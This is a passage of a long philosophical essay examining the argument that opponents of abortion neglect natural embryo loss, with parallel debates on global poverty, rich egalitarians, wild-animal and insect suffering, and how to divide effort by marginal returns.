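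Blackshaw and Rodger try to do better by dividing the deaths by cause. The most common cause is a chromosomal abnormality, usually an extra or missing chromosome, which few embryos survive. Doctors can't treat these abnormalities in the womb, and most affected embryos die before anyone has detected the pregnancy. Estimates vary for the share of losses these abnormalities cause, and Blackshaw and Rodger use 60%. The table gives their results for two loss rates, and the last column extends their method to the low end of Jarvis's range. All three columns leave out the third of losses in which no embryo may ever have formed.

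| Cause of death before birth | 63% loss rate (Ord) | 50% (midpoint) | 40% (Jarvis, low end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosomal abnormalities | 91 million (44%) | 53 million (37%) | 35 million (31%) |
| Induced abortion | 56 million (27%) | 56 million (39%) | 56 million (49%) |
| All other natural causes | 60 million (29%) | 35 million (24%) | 24 million (21%) |

Induced abortion ranks second to chromosomal abnormalities as a cause of death at Ord's loss rate, and first at the lower rates. Either way, it would be the largest cause that people can do much about, which is the main factual support for the narrower aim.

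The result depends partly on how one groups the deaths. Chromosomal abnormalities include many conditions, and women have abortions for many reasons. A campaigner needs to know how many deaths a given amount of effort would prevent, and grouping the deaths differently doesn't change that number.

Blackshaw and Rodger cite mixed evidence on whether restrictive laws reduce abortion. One study found similar abortion rates in countries with and without such laws, although poorer access to contraception may raise the rates where the laws are strict. Another found that modest restrictions in Eastern Europe reduced abortion rates by up to 25%. A 1999 study estimated that making abortion illegal again across the United States would lead to 440,000 more births a year, equal to less than 1% of the world's induced abortions.

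Some natural pregnancy losses are preventable too. Changes in lifestyle might reduce the risk of late miscarriage by up to 25%, though most miscarriages happen earlier. Surgeons can correct some abnormalities of the womb, and doctors can reduce the risk for women with antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that makes blood clot too easily. The evidence therefore supports only a difference of degree in how preventable the two kinds of death are.

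Berg rejects the whole appeal to what doctors can do now. She argues that the lack of a cure doesn't normally make people give up on a deadly disease, and it didn't make them give up on AIDS. Simkulet adds that defenders of the narrower aim opportunistically use "preventable" to mean only preventable with current technology.

Blackshaw and colleagues (2022) argue that opponents of abortion who believed natural embryo losses could not be prevented would have no reason to fund research, because it would not save any lives. That follows if the losses can never be prevented, but not if doctors just can't prevent them yet, because research is meant to find new treatments.

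Blackshaw and colleagues have a better reply. If scientists could stop ageing, they would save countless adults, yet critics of the pro-life view don't lobby for anti-ageing research, and nobody concludes that these critics place no value on adults. The analogy is good evidence that people can value lives without demanding research into everything that ends them. It is weaker as a defence of how opponents of abortion divide their effort, because perhaps the critics should support more ageing research too.

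Opponents of abortion also have a particular reason to avoid some of the research. Blackshaw and Rodger expect that developing gene editing for embryos in the womb would require experiments that destroy embryos, which people who consider embryos persons can't support. Some embryos saved from a chromosomal abnormality might also live for only a few days after birth. But neither problem applies to research into detecting pregnancy earlier, or into thrombophilia, a tendency to form blood clots that can cause miscarriage. Blackshaw and Rodger say opponents of abortion should support the research into earlier detection and accept that the thrombophilia research could prevent some deaths.

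Blackshaw and colleagues report that Colgrove asks three questions of anyone who wants a large shift of resources: what people are already doing about miscarriage, what they should do, and why. Simkulet begins to answer the second with proposals such as education, gene therapy and ectogenesis, but he doesn't estimate what each would cost or how many embryos it would save. Until someone makes those estimates, critics have a good case for funding more research but a weak one for moving most of the money now spent on opposing abortion.

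### Killing and letting die

Many people would oppose abortion first even if both kinds of death were equally preventable, because they believe doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. For example, pushing a child into a river seems worse than failing to rescue a child who has fallen in, even though the child drowns in both cases.

Blackshaw and Rodger survey several ways philosophers explain this difference between doing and allowing. Philippa Foot starts from the idea that a right not to suffer interference is stronger than a right to receive help. Someone who pushes the child starts a harmful sequence of events, while a bystander lets an existing one continue. For Jonathan Bennett, a person does harm when most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it. Almost all of the pusher's alternatives would have left the child safe, while most of the bystander's would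 have left the child to drown. Bennett thinks any moral difference lies in how hard the harm was to avoid. Fiona Woollard argues that people need protection from harm imposed by others if their bodies are to belong to them at all.

Henrik Friberg-Fernros uses the distinction to answer Simkulet. As Blackshaw and Rodger describe his account, an induced abortion involves two tragedies, a person's death and the human act of killing that person, while a natural loss involves only the death. Preventing an abortion therefore prevents something worse and deserves higher priority.

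Simkulet doubted in 2017 that this could make up for the difference in numbers. With Blackshaw and Rodger's figures of 151 million natural losses and 56 million abortions, an abortion would have to be about 2.7 times as bad as a natural loss for the totals to be equal. At the low end of Jarvis's range, with 59 million natural losses, it would have to be only 1.05 times as bad. The two-tragedies argument therefore requires a much smaller difference in badness if Jarvis's lower estimates are right.

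Berg has a more basic objection, which she takes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. Campaigners against abortion are bystanders to both abortions and natural losses, so if they fail to prevent either one, they are letting someone die, not killing. A rule against killing forbids people to have or perform abortions, but it doesn't obviously require them to put stopping other people's killings ahead of stopping natural deaths.

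According to Blackshaw and Rodger, Berg leaves out Pogge's next point, that citizens of a democracy help to maintain its laws and so bear some responsibility for the deaths those laws permit. Before 1860, Americans who owned no slaves still shared responsibility for the laws that allowed slavery. Similarly, opponents of abortion may share responsibility for abortions in their own country, even though they object to them.

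Pogge's argument restores part of the distinction. Anyone who accepts it has a special reason to campaign for a change in the law at home. The argument gives much less support to campaigns in other countries, and none to putting abortion ahead of other causes in private giving.

Christopher Tollefsen makes a related argument about governments in an article for Public Discourse. He holds that a state's first task is to protect everyone within its borders from attack. It must also promote their well-being, but because its resources are limited, it may decide prudently how much to do. On this view, a state that permits violence against its members fails at its main task, while spending little on preventing natural embryo loss is a choice about priorities. Tollefsen's principle does not make disease a minor concern, however, and governments that take this view of their duties still spend heavily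 on hospitals as well as police.

Blackshaw and Rodger support the distinction by comparing two newborns. One could expect a normal life and is deliberately killed. The other has a fatal, incurable chromosomal disorder, and the doctors let it die. Nearly everyone will see a moral difference, but the cases differ both in whether the baby is killed or allowed to die and in whether it could have lived. To isolate the first difference, we would have to give the second baby a treatable condition. Most people would regard letting that baby die as very serious, even if killing it would be worse. The original comparison therefore shows only that nobody has to fight incurable disorders, because the deaths they cause can't be prevented.

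Whether deaths from miscarriage, abortion and disease differ morally remains in dispute. Waters (2023), in *Miscarriage, Abortion, and Disease*, argues that Berg's case depends on these deaths being morally similar at a basic level, and that people who believe in personhood from conception have good reasons to deny that similarity.

### Would prevention save the same embryos?

Hershenov (2020), in *Do Pro-Lifers Believe What They Claim to Believe?*, offers a different explanation of why opponents of abortion don't demand a huge programme of miscarriage research. He points out that much of the likely prevention would happen before conception. Doctors might advise a couple to conceive at a different time, or select a healthier egg and sperm. A different embryo would then be conceived, and the one that would have died would never have existed.

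If so, prevention of this kind doesn't save anyone. A cure for heart disease lets a patient live longer, and a woman who decides against an abortion lets an existing fetus live. But a couple who delay conception replace a short life with someone else's longer one. Hershenov concludes that a short life doesn't harm an embryo that would otherwise never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

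He adds practical reasons. The burdens of prevention would fall on women rather than on the embryos saved, and many women who don't want to be pregnant would refuse the treatment. He compares this to a cancer cure that required a stranger to undergo chemotherapy. Some religious opponents of abortion also object to any method that relies on IVF.

Hershenov uses similar reasoning about the fire in a fertility clinic, where most people would save a child rather than frozen embryos. The embryos may not survive thawing, and there may be no woman willing to carry them, so a rescuer might choose the child for the same reason that an army surgeon first treats the soldier who is more likely to live. Hershenov replaces the child with a frozen baby who may not survive thawing and who would need to share a volunteer's kidneys for nine months. He finds it much less obvious that the rescuer should choose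 this baby over the embryos.

The non-identity argument is valuable because it doesn't depend on valuing embryos less. But it covers only some forms of prevention. A treatment given after conception, such as one for a clotting disorder, saves an embryo that already exists. Hershenov accepts this and says opponents of abortion should want considerably more research into such treatments, provided women use them voluntarily.

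Hershenov also admits that few ordinary opponents of abortion have thought about non-identity, so it can't explain most of their behaviour. He suspects a failure of imagination, since most embryos die before their parents know about them and hardly anyone pictures the loss. If the same number died in the ninth month, parents would see about 225 million stillborn babies a year, and he expects they would call for a massive research effort.

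That may be right, but it defends the sincerity of abortion opponents rather than their priorities. If a lack of imagination is all that keeps them from acting, their beliefs already give them reason to do more.

### Which extra beliefs count

The philosopher Joshua Shaw challenged the three objections in a reply to their authors. According to Blackshaw and colleagues, Shaw thinks that most academic critics target a particular reason for opposing abortion, and argue that it can't be opponents' actual reason because people who held it would also do something else, which opponents don't do. This is an argument about what motivates people, much like Ord's remark that few people really believe the Claim.

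Blackshaw and colleagues object that Shaw's version never reaches a conclusion about inconsistency. They propose another, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If people who oppose abortion for a certain reason should do something and don't do it, they are inconsistent.
2. People who oppose abortion for that reason should do it.
3. They don't do it.
4. So they are inconsistent.

Blackshaw and colleagues say that the first premise merely states what inconsistency involves. But "should" can mean two things. If it means what is actually right, the premise is false, because someone can fail to do the right thing through an honest mistake. They themselves argue that if killing turned out to be no worse than letting die, opponents of abortion who had believed otherwise would be mistaken but not inconsistent. The premise is true only if "should" means what people should do given everything else they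 believe. This is close to Broome's principle, which requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do.

On that reading, almost any extra belief can make someone's position consistent, and Blackshaw and colleagues accept this. They imagine a person who believes that frozen embryos have full moral value but suffer so badly that killing them is justified. They call the belief about suffering misguided, but say that it would remove the inconsistency. They are right, and the example shows that consistency can establish little. A councillor who believed that a guardian spirit was holding up the dam could consistently spend nothing on repairs.

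The more useful tests are whether people hold the extra belief for reasons unconnected with defending their priorities, and whether they accept what else it implies. The belief that killing is worse than letting die does well on the first test. Blackshaw and colleagues point out that it is part of the law and common to many cultures, and plenty of people who support legal abortion hold it too. However, people who hold it don't usually ignore disease to concentrate on preventing murder. The belief can justify putting abortion first, but it can't justify doing almost nothing about natural embryo loss.

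The belief that most natural losses are unpreventable also has independent support from medical research. Anyone who relies on it has to change their priorities if treatments improve, and has a reason to want them to improve. The belief that abortion is simply the most important issue is a poor justification for someone's priorities, because nobody could hold it independently of them.

Friberg-Fernros also uses the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that death is worse for someone with strong psychological connections to their own future. Embryos have no such connections, so on this view their deaths are less bad for them than an adult's death is for the adult. This could explain why someone would fund heart research before miscarriage research. But as Blackshaw and Rodger acknowledge, the view applies equally to natural and induced deaths before birth, so it can't explain the focus on abortion.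 It also makes death less bad for an aborted fetus, so anyone who relies on it has to base their opposition to abortion more on the wrongness of killing and less on what the fetus loses.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Blackshaw and colleagues agree with Shaw that each inconsistency argument must be judged on its merits. They also agree that if a critic could show that some minimum action against natural embryo loss is obligatory, pointing to other good works would not answer the criticism. They doubt that any critic has shown this, because the losses have so many causes.

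### Lower priority or indifference

Simkulet says his opponents keep defending a claim he accepts, that someone may consider induced abortion a more urgent problem than natural embryo loss. He objects to apparent indifference to natural loss. A ranking can't justify that indifference, since people who rank cancer above arthritis still want doctors to treat arthritis.

The two attitudes can look the same while nobody has an affordable remedy, but they would lead a person to act differently if one appeared. In his article for Public Discourse, Tollefsen imagines scientists discovering that a vitamin deficiency causes a large number of early losses. He is sure that doctors, and not only pro-life ones, would immediately try to make women aware of it. He seems likely to be right, which suggests that the present lack of effort is partly due to the lack of a remedy. But the doctors might be acting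 for the sake of people who want children, so their response would reveal little about how they value embryos.

Several defenders of the narrower aim also reject indifference to other harms. Blackshaw and colleagues write that focusing on abortion doesn't entitle anyone to ignore other issues. In a later paper that Simkulet quotes, Blackshaw says that people who regard all human life as equally valuable have at least some obligation to help reduce natural losses where possible. These concessions meet the weakest version of the demand for proportion, which requires only some effort. The remaining dispute is partly a factual one about whether opponents of abortion already make that effort.

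In their defence, Blackshaw reports that the Catholic Church looks after 26% of the world's healthcare facilities and, citing the research firm Barna Group, that US Christians are twice as likely as the general population to adopt children. Blackshaw and colleagues add in their 2021 rejoinder that churches opposed to abortion run large hunger relief programmes, that the Thomas More Society has lobbied for stricter laws on frozen embryos, and that embryo adoption happens almost entirely within the pro-life community.

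This is good evidence against the charge that opponents of abortion care about nobody after birth, but much weaker evidence that they try to prevent natural embryo loss. Hospitals and famine relief mostly help people who have already been born. The adoption figure describes Christians, many of whom support legal abortion, and the lobbying concerns frozen embryos. Blackshaw and Rodger describe medical research on miscarriage but don't report who pays for it, so it doesn't show what opponents of abortion contribute. Blackshaw and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by J. A. Bohn for the claim that opponents routinely work to prevent natural losses.

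The critics' evidence has gaps as well. Blackshaw and colleagues complain that Simkulet offers no data on what opponents of abortion neglect. Simkulet replies that the philosopher Rob Lovering has documented how rarely opponents adopt frozen embryos, but this evidence too concerns frozen embryos rather than those that die naturally. In *The inconsistency argument*, Simkulet attributes the inaction to "resolvable confusion" rather than moral negligence. If he is right, opponents who learn how many embryos die should do more, and surveys could test that prediction.

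Blackshaw and colleagues suggest comparing how much time and money opponents of abortion give to the causes critics mention with how much other people give. This would test whether opponents are less generous than average, but not whether they do enough by their own standards, since their beliefs give them a reason to help embryos that other people lack. A more direct measure would be the share of pro-life organisations' budgets that goes to preventing miscarriage. Hershenov wants polls on shifting research money towards miscarriage, with separate results for supporters of legal abortion and for opponents who know they have lost a child. He notes that some of those opponents have named, buried and mourned the child they lost.

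## The same argument applied to poverty and wild animals

Many people say that a life in a poor country is worth as much as one in a rich country, or that animals shouldn't suffer needlessly, but do very little about poverty or the suffering of wild animals. If the argument about natural embryo loss refutes the belief that embryos are persons, a parallel argument might refute these beliefs too. Anyone who wants to keep them has to find a difference between the cases or a fault in the argument.

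### A parody and its limits

Cold Button Issues makes this point in a satirical review of *The scourge* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. The narrator's friend wears a new emerald brooch worth $5,001. She has heard that $5,000 given to a good charity would save a life, but she concludes that foreigners don't matter because people who call all lives equal still prefer a nice vacation. The narrator eats veal because few people act on the belief that animal suffering is wrong, and has mortgaged the great-grandchildren's future to pay for a mansion. Ord is an awkward target for this satire because he helped start the movement and has argued at length for concern about future generations.

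One commenter replies that the parody doesn't address Ord's reductio, which depends on a conclusion being absurd, not on how people behave. The commenter adds that behavior would be weak evidence anyway, because nearly everyone falls short of their own moral standards, including Kantians who sometimes lie and utilitarians who give less to charity than they say they should.

Another commenter answers that the same argument works against effective altruists without mentioning their conduct. Effective altruists start from the common belief that future people have value and conclude that society should spend vast sums on strange projects, even at the expense of urgent needs, which many people find absurd. A third commenter gives the example of paying AI researchers with money that could have saved children in Africa. The first commenter accepts that absurd implications would be a reason to doubt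 effective altruism, and insists only that critics point to those implications rather than to behaviour.

This reply answers the parody, but Ord still has to explain why the absurd conclusion counts against the belief about embryos when a similar conclusion doesn't count against the belief about future people. Both arguments rely on a premise about how much people must do for those who matter. Someone who finds the conclusion about future people absurd can reject that premise and still believe that future people matter. Opponents of abortion can likewise reject Ord's premise that "we must do our utmost" and keep their belief about embryos.

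### How much a belief can demand

The best-known attempt to state such a premise comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and adds a principle that comes in two strengths:

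- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Moderate:** if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Singer argues that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death. Neither version of the principle makes an exception when the people in need are far away or when many others could help. Singer considers the argument that if £5 from everybody would be enough, nobody has to give more than £5. He replies that this would follow only if everybody else actually gave £5.

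The strong principle, which Singer thinks is correct, requires people to give until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. That would leave a donor living much like a refugee. The moderate principle may allow a donor to stop sooner, but Singer thinks it would still shrink the consumer society or even end it. He accepts that very few people will give this much, and says it would hardly be honest to treat this as evidence that they have no duty to do so.

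Berg wants to move research money from heart disease to miscarriage. The moderate principle doesn't require this, because research on heart disease is morally significant. The strong principle requires it only if the money would do more good against miscarriage, which nobody has shown. Both principles would require people who believe that embryos are persons to give up some luxuries to pay for promising research on miscarriage, and most people would not find that absurd.

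Singer also considers people who believe that famine relief only postpones starvation, because the population will keep growing. He replies that they should support population control instead. Their belief changes where they should direct their effort, but not how much effort they should make. Similarly, opponents of abortion can appeal to their other beliefs to explain why they don't support a particular programme, but they still have to say which programme they support instead.

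Many philosophers object that morality leaves people room for their own projects. Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) defends a permission to give one's own interests extra but limited weight. How much the same belief demands then depends on the size of that weight. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A donor who believes that distant lives matter as much as her own earns $60,000 a year and can send money to people living on $1,000. If she must count everyone's interests equally, she should give until she has $1,000 left. If she may count her own interests ten times as heavily, she may stop at $10,000, and at sixty times she may keep everything.

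In a later postscript, Singer rejects a view he attributes to John Arthur, that people may favour their own interests simply because they are their own. He thinks moral judgements must be impartial. He allows that society may run better if people look after their own lives first, but says the "extreme evil" of starvation overrides such rules. He also concedes that the moderate principle is too weak, since someone could sincerely regard fashionable clothes as morally significant and so avoid giving.

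Some version of Scheffler's permission seems plausible, and most people live as if they had it. However, it limits only how much people must sacrifice. A campaigner who has already decided to give away a tenth of her income can't use it to justify giving all of that tenth to one cause.

### Cohen's rich egalitarians

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen asked a similar question about people who believe in economic equality and keep a lot of money. He examines their reasons in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (Cohen, 2000) and in his lecture *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*. In the lecture, he recalls a radio phone-in with Harold Lever, a millionaire in the British Labour Party. A caller asked why Lever didn't pay off the party's debts, since he would still have plenty left. Lever gave no answer, and the host didn't think he owed one. Cohen counts himself among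 these egalitarians, since he earns a relatively high income and gives away only a small fraction of it.

Cohen assumes that rich egalitarians are sincere and asks how they can also believe that their behaviour fits their principles. A rich man who admits that he ought to give more has at best an excuse for keeping his money, but his beliefs are consistent. The people who puzzle Cohen don't admit any failure, so they need a justification, which would show that keeping the money isn't wrong.

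The table summarises the main justifications and Cohen's answers.

| Reason for keeping the money | Cohen's answer |
|---|---|
| Giving won't end the division between rich and poor | Consistent, if the person objects to division and not to injustice |
| One donor can't ensure that anyone has a good life | Fails for the very rich, who could pay for someone's operation |
| A gift is a drop in the ocean | Rescuing twenty people is important even if five million need rescue |
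| Equality is the state's job | Unequal shares can be unjust whatever the state's role |
| The basic injustice is unequal power | Unequal income is unjust too, and a donor can reduce it |
| Deciding to give is a heavier burden than paying tax | A standing order at the bank removes most of the burden |
| Giving when one's peers don't puts one's family at a disadvantage | Has some substance |
| People used to wealth feel deprived without it | Has some substance, if equality concerns welfare and not just resources |
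| Wealth gives its owner influence to use for equality | Sometimes credible, depending on a country's politics |

Cohen's argument about standing orders is a reply to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that it is reasonable to support a tax and still refuse to give the same sum voluntarily. Cohen imagines a voter who can vote for an Equality Party and also sign a standing order to give the money voluntarily. The vote takes effect only if it decides the election, and the order takes effect only if the party loses. Either would cost her the same amount. If she is willing to cast the vote, she can't refuse to sign the order on the ground that signing takes too much willpower.

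She could still refuse to give because her neighbours won't. Cohen takes this worry more seriously. A father may find it hard to explain to his daughter why she can't have a bicycle when the boy next door has one. Parents in an unequal society also have reason to save for misfortunes that an equal society would insure their children against. Cohen doesn't estimate how strong these reasons are, and reaches no final verdict on rich egalitarians. The reasons seem to justify keeping a reserve, but not keeping nearly everything. Someone who keeps a fortune for its influence also has to use that influence, and other people can check whether she does.

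Chris Freiman and a co-author think Cohen was too lenient. In *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't Be So Rich* (2020), they argue that the usual reasons for not donating also imply that citizens have no duty to promote egalitarian institutions, a conclusion most egalitarians can't accept. For example, if one donation is too small to matter, so is one vote. Other critics think Cohen asks too much, and *If You're an Egalitarian … so What?* (2022) discusses that objection.

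People's obligations also depend on why they hold the belief. Cohen points out that someone can think something would be good without feeling obliged to bring it about, as a person might wish London had more neo-Gothic buildings without joining a society to promote them. He most strongly challenges people who think that inequality is unjust, that they benefit from it, and that they could pass the benefit on to those who lose by it. Few people benefit from natural embryo loss in this way, so his argument gives opponents of abortion less reason to act than it gives rich egalitarians.

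### Wild animals

Wild-animal suffering is a closer parallel to natural embryo loss. Animal advocates mostly oppose farming, which people are responsible for. Hardly anyone tries to prevent suffering in nature, though there may be far more of it. Huemer (2016) cites an estimate that people slaughter 40 to 60 billion land animals for food each year. Matthew Adelstein, in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, puts the number of insects at about 100 million for every person. With eight billion people, there would be about 16 million living insects for each land animal slaughtered in a year. Even a tiny chance that insects suffer would then be a reason to take their suffering seriously.

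The size of this harm is much less certain than the number of embryos that die. Nobody knows whether insects feel pain, or whether a typical insect's life contains more bad than good. Adelstein thinks most insects live bad lives, partly because many die young and painfully. He suspects most of them starve, but admits the data are poor.

One defence of animal advocates is that people are responsible for farming and not for nature. A commenter on the Forum suggests that most people think this way, even if it seems odd to someone who judges actions only by their consequences. The defence works well for advocates' own diets, since customers pay for farms to continue. It works less well for their campaigns, because advocates are bystanders to the suffering on other people's farms, just as they are to suffering in the wild. Opponents of abortion are in a similar position with other people's abortions.

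Advocates might also not have thought about the problem. The same commenter says that getting from caring about animals to worrying about wild ones takes several non-obvious steps of reasoning. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts the advocates' sincerity, but it no longer applies once someone has explained those steps to the advocates.

Another commenter, who admits to not working on wild animals ("guilty as charged"), worries that any significant intervention would have devastating side effects. The economist Bryan Caplan gives an extreme example in *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1*. If bees would be better off dead, exterminating them would be a kindness to them, but many people would probably starve without bees to pollinate crops. Side effects give animal advocates a better reason for caution than most opponents of abortion have, because treating a pregnant woman's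 clotting disorder doesn't endanger an ecosystem.

The Forum review offers a further defence, that nobody can help wild animals yet but activism might spread compassion that helps them later. It admits that this could be a rationalisation. One test is whether advocates welcome research into how wild animals suffer and what might help, since research carries few of the risks of intervention. Adelstein supports much more research into insect consciousness, though he doubts that it would settle the question.

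### Caplan's insects and Huemer's farms

Caplan uses insects to attack the case against animal farming itself. In *Bugs*, he points out that everyone kills insects by walking around and living in houses, and says he has never heard even a strict vegan condemn it. He then applies what he calls the Argument from Conscience: if even the scrupulous advocates of a view don't live by it, they probably don't believe it, which means it is probably false. He concludes that killing insects probably isn't wrong, and that if insects don't count, there is less reason to think that mice, cows or pigs do.

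Michael Huemer, an ethical vegetarian and a philosopher whom Caplan greatly admires, replies in *Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (Including Bugs)* that people should judge arguments and not the advocates who make them. Thomas Jefferson opposed slavery and owned slaves, but that didn't make slavery right. Caplan answers in *Reply to Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (including Bugs)* that Jefferson's hypocrisy did "slightly" undermine the case against slavery. He is defending a mild form of the inference ridiculed in the story of the emerald brooch. His evidence about conduct is also incomplete. A reader of *Bugs* pointed him to Brian Tomasik, who has compared the cost-effectiveness of different ways to reduce insect suffering.

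In a guest post, Huemer gives a stronger reply, that farming could be wrong even if killing insects isn't. Farm animals are more intelligent and may suffer more, and people would have to sacrifice far less to stop farming them than to stop killing insects. He then considers the view that suffering is less bad when the victim is less intelligent. Even if an animal's suffering is only a thousandth as bad as a human's, he argues, mistreating 50 billion animals is as bad as torturing 50 million people.

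Caplan (2016) rejects the figure of one thousandth. He thinks the badness of suffering rises much faster than intelligence, and says he would sacrifice a million cows to save one person if cows gave people no enjoyment. Even a millionth may be too high to support his position. If he would sacrifice a million farm animals but no more, farming 50 billion of them would be as bad as treating 50,000 people the same way. He would need a lower value, or would have to count the pleasure that billions of people get from eating meat.

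Caplan also disputes the point about how much people would have to give up. Nobody could stop killing insects altogether, but people could kill many fewer. He cites an estimate that American cars alone kill more than 30 trillion insects a year, and says he would much rather drive 10% less than give up animal products. This is a good reply to Huemer, but it also makes it easier to accept the conclusion that people should kill fewer insects. One of Caplan's readers remarked that driving 10% less is far less crazy than the view that people may torture animals for trivial benefits. In Huemer's dialogue *Day 4*, a vegetarian faces a similar challenge about pesticides and proposes to settle the question of factory-farmed meat first.

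Nine years after *Bugs*, in *Ethics and Insecticide*, Caplan restated his argument as a reductio, without mentioning what vegetarians do. He argues that if animal suffering is morally important, so is insect suffering, and then driving a car or building a house is monstrous. He considers that absurd and concludes that animal suffering is not important in the way Huemer thinks. Caplan admits that at least two friends found his arguments so bad that they converted to the opposite view.

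In this form, the dispute is about which judgement to trust. Caplan compares the claim that it is wrong to cause enormous suffering to build a swimming pool with the claim that it is fine to cause ants such suffering for that purpose. He finds the second far more plausible, so he gives up the first. He also accuses Huemer of ignoring his own advice to start with particular cases instead of general principles. Huemer has argued that insects raise too many controversial questions to be a useful starting point, according to an exchange on Econlib.

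Adelstein has the best answer to the restated argument. He imagines scientists discovering that every square inch of wall is a conscious being in agony. Building houses would then be terrible, and nobody could refute this by saying that building houses is obviously fine, because people formed that opinion when they thought walls felt nothing. The opinion that it is fine to build over an ant's nest may have a similar origin, since many people assume that ants feel nothing. Adelstein suggests checking each step of such an argument to find the surprising one. In the argument about insects, he thinks the surprising step is the factual claim that insects experience most of the world's suffering, not the moral claim that suffering is bad.

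His answer doesn't prove that insects matter. Someone might accept that ants feel pain, imagine it vividly, and still see nothing wrong with the swimming pool. That judgement would be real evidence for Caplan's view, and Caplan says he makes it himself. But most people who find it absurd to worry about insects have not gone through those steps, so their reaction is weak evidence.

### When the argument proves too much

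Adelstein's method is also useful for natural embryo loss. Most people don't know how many embryos die, so Ord's Conclusion may seem absurd to them partly because the number surprises them. Their surprise is not evidence against the belief that embryos are persons. The fertility clinic fire case avoids this problem because the rescuer knows exactly how many embryos are on the tray, though Hershenov's point about their poor chances of survival still applies.

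A critic should also test the premise about effort on one of their own beliefs. Suppose a critic who thinks distant strangers matter as much as neighbours tells opponents of abortion to put everything else aside to save embryos. By the same standard, the critic should put everything else aside to fight malaria. If that seems too much to ask, the standard is probably wrong, and the critic has not yet found anything wrong with the belief about embryos.

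The argument is stronger when a critic uses it to request a specific, modest action. Hershenov already accepts such a request for research into treatments that would save existing embryos, and animal advocates would find it hard to refuse to support research on wild animals. The critic can make either request without claiming that people must devote their lives to the largest harm they believe in. Similarly, the resident below the dam could ask the council for a cheap siren, and her giving too little to charity would not justify a refusal.

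## When effort should be in proportion to the harm

On the strictest reading of "proportionate", the council would divide its safety money in the ratio of the harms, 20 to 1 in favour of the dam. But a council that wants to save as many lives as possible should do this only in special circumstances, because the best division also depends on how much each extra dollar would achieve and on what others already spend.

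### Dividing a fixed budget

Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money, time or computing power. Usually each extra unit does less good than the one before. *Concave and convex altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard rule for this situation, which is to spend on the option with the best marginal returns until another option has better returns, then switch. Someone who follows the rule ends up with the same marginal value on everything she funds. If her last dollar did more good on one harm than on another, she could do more good by moving a dollar from the second to the first.

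A simple formula shows what this implies. Let S be the size of a harm and x the effort spent against it, and suppose that the marginal value of effort is S divided by x^σ. The number σ (sigma) measures how quickly returns fall. If σ is 1, doubling the effort halves the value of the next unit, and if σ is 2, doubling the effort cuts it to a quarter. For two harms, equal marginal value means that

S₁ / x₁^σ = S₂ / x₂^σ

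and therefore that

x₁ / x₂ = (S₁ / S₂)^(1/σ)

Effort should therefore be proportional to S^(1/σ), which equals S only when σ is 1. The table shows the best way to divide 101 units of effort between a harm of 100 and a harm of 1.

| σ | Best ratio of effort | Effort on the harm of 100 | Effort on the harm of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 10,000 to 1 | 100.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 91.8 | 9.2 |

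When returns fall slowly, reducing the larger harm remains the better use of money until it has taken almost the whole budget. When they fall quickly, the funder soon runs out of good ways to reduce the larger harm and does better by spending on the smaller one. For the council, the best ratio of spending on the larger harm to spending on the smaller would be 400 to 1, 20 to 1 or about 4.5 to 1, depending on how quickly returns fall.

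Ord's demand that people do "almost everything in our power" about natural embryo loss is close to the top row. Someone who accepted all his figures but thought returns fall quickly could recommend dividing effort much more evenly.

The formula assumes that a given effort would prevent the same share of either harm. If it wouldn't, S has to be multiplied by tractability. A harm of 100 that is a hundred times harder to reduce than a harm of 1 deserves the same effort as the smaller harm, whatever the value of σ.

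### How quickly returns fall

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another Forum post, explains why marginal returns might follow a formula of this kind. A funder could rank every possible grant by the good it does per dollar and fund them from best to worst. Mediocre grants are much more common than excellent ones, so she can spend more if she lowers her standard. If the total she can spend doubles each time she halves the minimum good per dollar she accepts, σ is 1; if it quadruples, σ is ½.

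Estimates of σ differ. According to the post, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, used 0.375 in 2021 for the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. At that value, a harm twice as large as another should get about 6.3 times as much money. According to the same post, Open Philanthropy later described returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. In that case σ is 1, and spending should be exactly proportional to the harm.

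Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made a good argument that the expected benefits of research on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. For example, if nobody has any idea whether a cure will cost $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion to find, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same chance of success.

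Returns may fall much more slowly for delivering a known remedy than for researching a new one. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, compare two hypothetical malaria charities. They measure cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a charity that distributes bednets, the multiple might fall only from 1,100 for the first $10 million to 1,000 for the next $10 million, because the charity can repeat the work in a new place. For a charity that researches treatments, it might fall from 2,000 to 500, because there are few suitable scientists left to hire.

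A funder with $30 million should give the first $10 million to research and the other $20 million to bednets. All of the money goes to fighting malaria, so the size of the harm doesn't affect this split. The size matters when the funder compares malaria with another problem.

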